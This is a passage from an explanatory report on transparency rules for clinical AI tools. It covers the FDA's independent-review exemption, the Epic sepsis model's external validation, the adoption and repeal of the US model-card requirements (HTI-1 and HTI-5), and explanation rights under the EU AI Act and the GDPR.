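The exemption is easiest to defend if clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation will usually catch an error. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. In 20 of those, the basis reveals the error, for example by showing that the patient meets only one of three required conditions. If clinicians read the basis half the time and then recognise four in five of the visible errors, they catch eight. If they always read it, they catch 16. They can catch the 30 hidden errors only through what they know about the patient or the tool's track record.

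These numbers are invented, but in the evidence described earlier, explanations rarely protected clinicians from wrong advice. Physicians in the CORA experiment had the time and information that the FDA considers necessary for independent review, yet they usually gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support the tool's wrong one.

The FDA's 2026 discussion paper is more cautious about users than the exemption. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the FDA acknowledges that some users may be unable to identify incorrect outputs and may rely on them to their detriment. This concern applies most obviously to patients, but the FDA also asks whether generalists are at greater risk than specialists. A family doctor who reviews the basis for a cancer treatment recommendation may understand every sentence and still not know that an important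 study is missing.

A more modest defence of the exemption is that doctors have always used textbooks and guidelines without FDA review, and that regulating every program that applies a published rule would be expensive and might keep useful tools off the market. This argument requires only that the software leave doctors no worse off than a textbook would, not that they catch most errors. It works well for a program that quotes a dosing rule, but less well for a statistical model that finds its own patterns in patient records, because there is no published rule to compare those patterns with.

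The FDA says that some developers may need usability testing to check whether their software meets the independent-review criterion. Such tests would be more informative if they included wrong recommendations. A developer could show one group of clinicians the recommendations alone and another group the same recommendations with their basis, then compare how many wrong ones each group rejected and how many right ones it accepted. If both groups accepted the same errors, being able to read the basis would not have helped clinicians catch them.

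## What developers must disclose in the United States and the European Union

When a sepsis tool fails to flag a patient, the clinician has no recommendation to review, so even careful review of every recommendation can't catch the error. Only figures on the tool's overall performance can show how often this happens, and hospitals mostly depend on developers for those figures.

### The Epic sepsis model

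Hundreds of US hospitals have used a sepsis model from Epic, the health-record supplier. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The model flagged 6,971 stays, about 840 of which involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Clinicians had failed to give antibiotics in time in only 183 of the cases it caught, so most of its correct alerts concerned patients whom staff were already treating.

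Tests of the first version at other hospitals produced AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Some hospitals therefore got the performance Epic reported, but a hospital that knew only Epic's figure couldn't tell whether it would too.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. The first was a regression formula with the same weights everywhere. The second combines many decision trees, is trained on each hospital's patients and uses a different definition of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested this version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Its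 performance still varied a lot between institutions, and most of its alerts were false.

The new version seems clearly better, but so much changed at once that the comparison doesn't show whether the more complex model was the reason. Local training also makes disclosure harder, because each hospital now has its own version of the model and no national figure describes the one its doctors use. The study recommends that every hospital test the model on its own patients.

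### The 31 source attributes

The US government tried to make developers disclose this kind of information through its certification programme for health-record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, runs the programme. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for a Medicare programme that affects their payments. Certified developers serve more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians, according to *HHS rule goes into effect after pushback from Epic, Amazon* in Becker's Hospital Review.

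ONC published the HTI-1 rule in January 2024, after Epic, Amazon and Google opposed the draft. From January 2025, developers who supplied a predictive tool with certified software had to give users 31 "source attributes", a set of facts about the tool that is often called a model card. The table gives invented examples for a sepsis alert.

| Group | Attributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Gives the probability of sepsis within six hours; the developer paid for the work |
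| Purpose | 4 | Helps ward staff decide which adults to examine |
| Uses to avoid | 2 | Not for pregnant women |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Trained on patients at three city hospitals; uses age but not race |
| Fairness in development | 2 | The developer compared missed cases by sex and ethnicity |
| Outside validation | 4 | A university tested it at two rural hospitals |
| Measured performance | 5 | AUC of 0.84 on the developer's data and 0.76 at the rural hospitals |
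| Monitoring | 4 | The developer checks accuracy every six months; no results from this hospital yet |
| Updates | 2 | The developer retrains it once a year |

Developers had to give users access to the information in plain language, on the screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). They also had to assess and manage the risks of their predictive tools.

All of this is system-level information, so even a complete model card wouldn't tell the doctor why her 71-year-old patient's risk is 50%.

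HTI-1 required developers to disclose information about their tools but not to test them. A developer whose tool had no outside validation could state that the information wasn't available, and the rule gave hospitals no independent way to check the figures that developers reported. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the rule also didn't cover tools that a developer's customers built or added themselves.

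A model card could still expose a serious mistake before anyone used the tool. In a letter defending the requirement, the California Department of Justice (2026) cites a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used healthcare costs to measure need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so it underestimated how ill they were. A hospital committee that read "output: predicted cost" on the model card could have asked whether cost was the right thing to predict. An explanation of one patient's score, such as a list of recent admissions and prescriptions, would have been less likely to raise that question because those look like sensible reasons for extra care.

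### Why the government removed them

ONC proposed dropping the source attributes in December 2025 and published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. The rule takes effect on 28 December. ONC had planned to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but removed only 14 after receiving more than 6,400 public comments. It still dropped the model card requirement. The criterion for decision support remains, but without the source attributes, users' access to them, or the developer's duty to manage risks, according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026).

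In the proposal, ONC argued that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to use this information, that the expected benefits had not appeared, that the rule didn't bind other technology companies working in healthcare, and that dropping it would encourage innovation. It gave similar reasons for the final rule. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post, adds that ONC considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare.

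The health department estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost. Hospitals may not see much of the money. ONC assumes that developers will invest their savings in new technology rather than lower their prices (Legal 500, *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*, 2026).

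### Did anyone read them?

ONC wrote in the proposal that it had found "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened a source attribute. For the final rule, it relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Developers are in a good position to know, because their software could record who opens a model card, but they also had a financial interest in ending the requirement. A published count of how many users opened the cards would have been more convincing.

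Few clinicians may have looked at the model cards, since they seldom have time at the bedside. But AMIA (2026), an association of more than 6,000 health informatics professionals, objected that bedside use was the wrong measure, because health systems request and review model cards when they decide whether to adopt a tool. If a committee reads a card and rejects a bad sepsis model, thousands of patients benefit even if no doctor who treats them has read the card.

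AMIA also called the removal premature, because developers had been complying for less than a year when ONC proposed it. It asked how ONC had searched for evidence and monitored the requirement. These questions are reasonable, since one would not expect published studies so soon even if the model cards were useful. But the lack of evidence also weakens the case for keeping the cards, because nobody has shown that they led hospitals to choose better tools or prevented harm to patients.

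Supporters of the requirement mostly offered evidence that people want the information. The AMIA cites an American Medical Association survey in which 78% of physicians considered it useful to have information about how an AI's performance is monitored, and 72% said the same of validation data. The California letter cites a 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90% of the more than 150 respondents considered transparency important. People who join such a coalition probably care more about transparency than most, and people who call information important may not read it.

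The AMIA's physician members said they wouldn't trust a decision-support tool unless they could see how its developer trained it, even if they didn't always look. This could be reasonable if doctors expect someone else to look for them, but a disclosure that nobody reads would give them false reassurance.

California's inquiry into hospitals, which began in 2022, is more informative because it covered what hospitals did in practice. Many relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and hospitals generally had little insight into how vendors built their models. Their answers may largely predate the model cards, so they show that hospitals lacked this information but can't show whether the cards later supplied it.

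The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). Hospital and clinician commenters objected that without standard disclosures, vetting AI would shift to them, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

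### What US hospitals can still ask for

Developers may keep publishing model cards voluntarily, and a hospital can still demand the 31 attributes in its contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals do this and ask for the attributes again with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may not employ anyone who can interpret the information. The AMIA also worries that developers will charge extra for features that certification used to guarantee.

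Other federal rules cover part of the gap. Developers of tools that are medical devices must meet the FDA's requirements, but many tools in health records fall outside device review. The nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether a tool uses characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. However, no rule will require developers to tell hospitals which inputs a tool uses.

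ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of 2026. It hasn't committed to any new transparency requirement.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union is moving in the opposite direction, though more slowly than it planned. Its 2024 AI Act puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and a clinical tool can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

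One way is to be a medical device that needs certification by an outside body. EU device law puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in this group. It has no equivalent of the US exemption for software whose basis a doctor can review. In its 2017 *Snitem* ruling, the EU Court of Justice held that a program is a device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses. A tool that recommended an apixaban dose would therefore probably be a device in the EU, even if it quoted the guideline accurately.

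The other way a system can be classed as high-risk is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes emergency patient triage, systems that rank emergency calls or prioritize ambulance dispatch, and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it only does a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. Software that assesses a person's health to decide how long they should wait would probably count as profiling.

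Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its deployer (the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. This information overlaps heavily with the 31 source attributes in the US rules.

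Article 13 doesn't clearly require an explanation of each output. The instructions must describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which suggests that some compliant systems won't have that ability. A developer could argue that a doctor can interpret "50%" if the instructions show that about half of patients with that score deteriorated. A stricter regulator might reply that the doctor can't use the figure appropriately without knowing whether it already accounts for her patient's frailty.

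Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias. In the trial mentioned earlier, however, training in AI didn't fully protect physicians from flawed suggestions.

### Who has a right to an explanation

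Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system. The right applies if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

This right covers only systems listed in Annex III, so most clinical AI falls outside it. The table shows how these rules apply to some typical tools, assuming the devices need third-party certification.

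| Tool | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting patients who arrive at an emergency department | Yes | Yes |
| Ranking emergency calls for an ambulance service | Yes | Yes |
| Deciding who qualifies for publicly funded home care | Yes, if a public authority uses it | Yes, on the same condition |
| Warning of sepsis on a ward | Yes, as a device | Probably not |
| Detecting cancer on a scan | Yes, as a device | No |
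| Checking a drug dose | Yes, as a device | No |

Under Article 86, a man who waits four hours because triage software gave him a low priority can ask for an explanation, but a woman whose cancer an image-reading tool missed can't. This is a little odd, because a missed cancer can do far more harm than a long wait. One reason for the difference may be that triage, like the rationing of dialysis discussed earlier, involves choosing between people with competing claims.

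Some tools are hard to classify. A hospital that uses the ward system's scores to decide which of two patients gets its only free intensive care bed is arguably doing triage. But the high-risk category depends mainly on intended purpose, and the developer may have intended the system only as a warning. A tool that ranks patients for dialysis could fall under the entry on eligibility for healthcare services if a public hospital uses it on an authority's behalf.

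### Later dates and the position of medical devices

The duties for high-risk systems have not yet started. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review). The right to an explanation will probably have little effect before December 2027, because it applies only to systems classified as high-risk.

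Medical devices could also be exempted from most of these duties before they take effect. In December 2025, as part of a separate reform of device law, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a section of the AI Act where Articles 13 and 14 don't apply directly. The Commission would instead have to take the Act's requirements into account when writing more detailed rules for devices. If the EU adopts this change, what a doctor learns about a sepsis alert or an image-reading tool would depend mainly on device law. That law already requires instructions covering a device's purpose, performance and risks, but it wasn't written with machine learning in mind and has no equivalent of the Act's provision on automation bias.

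### Data protection and automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already provides one European right to an explanation. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what a company must disclose about an automated decision, in a case about credit rather than medicine. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision. Dun & Bradstreet Austria had to describe the "procedure and principles actually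 applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz notizen, *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*).

The credit-scoring company didn't have to disclose the algorithm itself, and the judgment adds that a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation, because the woman it scored couldn't understand it. A counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, might be enough. If a company claims that the information contains a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) summarises.

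The word "actually" implies that the explanation has to be faithful, so a hospital that gave patients a plausible post-hoc explanation might break the law without knowing it.

### When a clinician makes the decision

Most clinical decisions involve a person, so they probably fall outside this part of the GDPR. If a doctor reads the ward system's score, examines the 71-year-old woman and decides to keep her on the ward, the decision isn't based solely on automated processing.

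The law is less clear if the doctor's involvement is a formality. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. If triage nurses changed the software's priority for only two of 1,000 patients, a patient could argue that the software had effectively made the decision. This would be much harder to argue if the nurses changed 150, although the Court has set no percentage.

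The comparison with credit isn't exact. In *SCHUFA*, one company produced the score and another acted on it, so the customer risked getting an explanation from neither. A hospital that runs triage software on its own patients is responsible for both steps. Nurses may also agree with the software because it is usually right, and a low override rate doesn't show whether they agree with it or defer to it. A hospital could show that its nurses exercise judgment by recording the nurses' assessments before they see the software's.

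The GDPR is stricter about automated decisions that use health data, which generally need the patient's explicit consent or a law that permits them for reasons of substantial public interest. A hospital therefore has a strong reason to keep a clinician involved, so the right to an explanation of automated decisions will seldom apply to its patients. Patients can still ask for a copy of their personal data, which should normally include a stored risk score, but the copy doesn't have to explain the score.

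Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap because it covers decisions made "on the basis of" an AI system's output, even if a person made the final choice. From December 2027, a triage patient should be able to get an explanation, whether the nurse considered the software's advice carefully or merely approved it. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

### What each regime provides

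The rules differ in whom they help.

| | Clinician | Hospital | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| US certification until 28 December 2026 | Access to the 31 attributes | The same facts, for choosing and monitoring tools | No direct right |
| US certification from 28 December 2026 | Whatever the hospital or developer provides | Whatever its contract requires | No direct right |
| AI Act, medical devices, from August 2028 unless the law changes | Outputs she can interpret and override | Instructions on purpose, accuracy and limits | No right under Article 86 |
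| AI Act, emergency triage, from December 2027 | Outputs she can interpret and override | Instructions on purpose, accuracy and limits | Notice that staff use the system, and an explanation on request |
| GDPR, now | No direct right | A duty to explain automated decisions | An explanation if the decision was solely automated |

Clinicians get the least from the current rules. In the studies described earlier, they mostly asked about the individual case, but the US attributes never covered individual cases, and under the GDPR the explanation goes to the patient. The FDA's recommendation to show relevant facts about each patient comes closest to meeting clinicians' needs, but it isn't binding. Article 13 could eventually give them more if regulators interpret it strictly.

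Hospitals have benefited most from disclosure, and the difference between the US and EU systems will be greatest for them. Once the EU duties apply, a small hospital in Austria will receive a tool's accuracy and known limits by law, while a similar hospital in Ohio will have to negotiate for that information unless another rule applies. Both will still need to test the tool on their own patients. Epic's published AUC could not replace local testing in Michigan, and putting it on a model card would not have made it less misleading.

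A patient's right to an explanation also depends on what the developer has told the hospital. Suppose a man with chest pain waits three hours in a European emergency department in 2028 and asks why. The hospital can say that the software gave him a low priority and a nurse agreed, but it may not know why the software did so. Article 86 requires the hospital to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which may not include the model's internal reasons. A hospital that wants to give a better answer should check, before buying the software, whether it can provide one.
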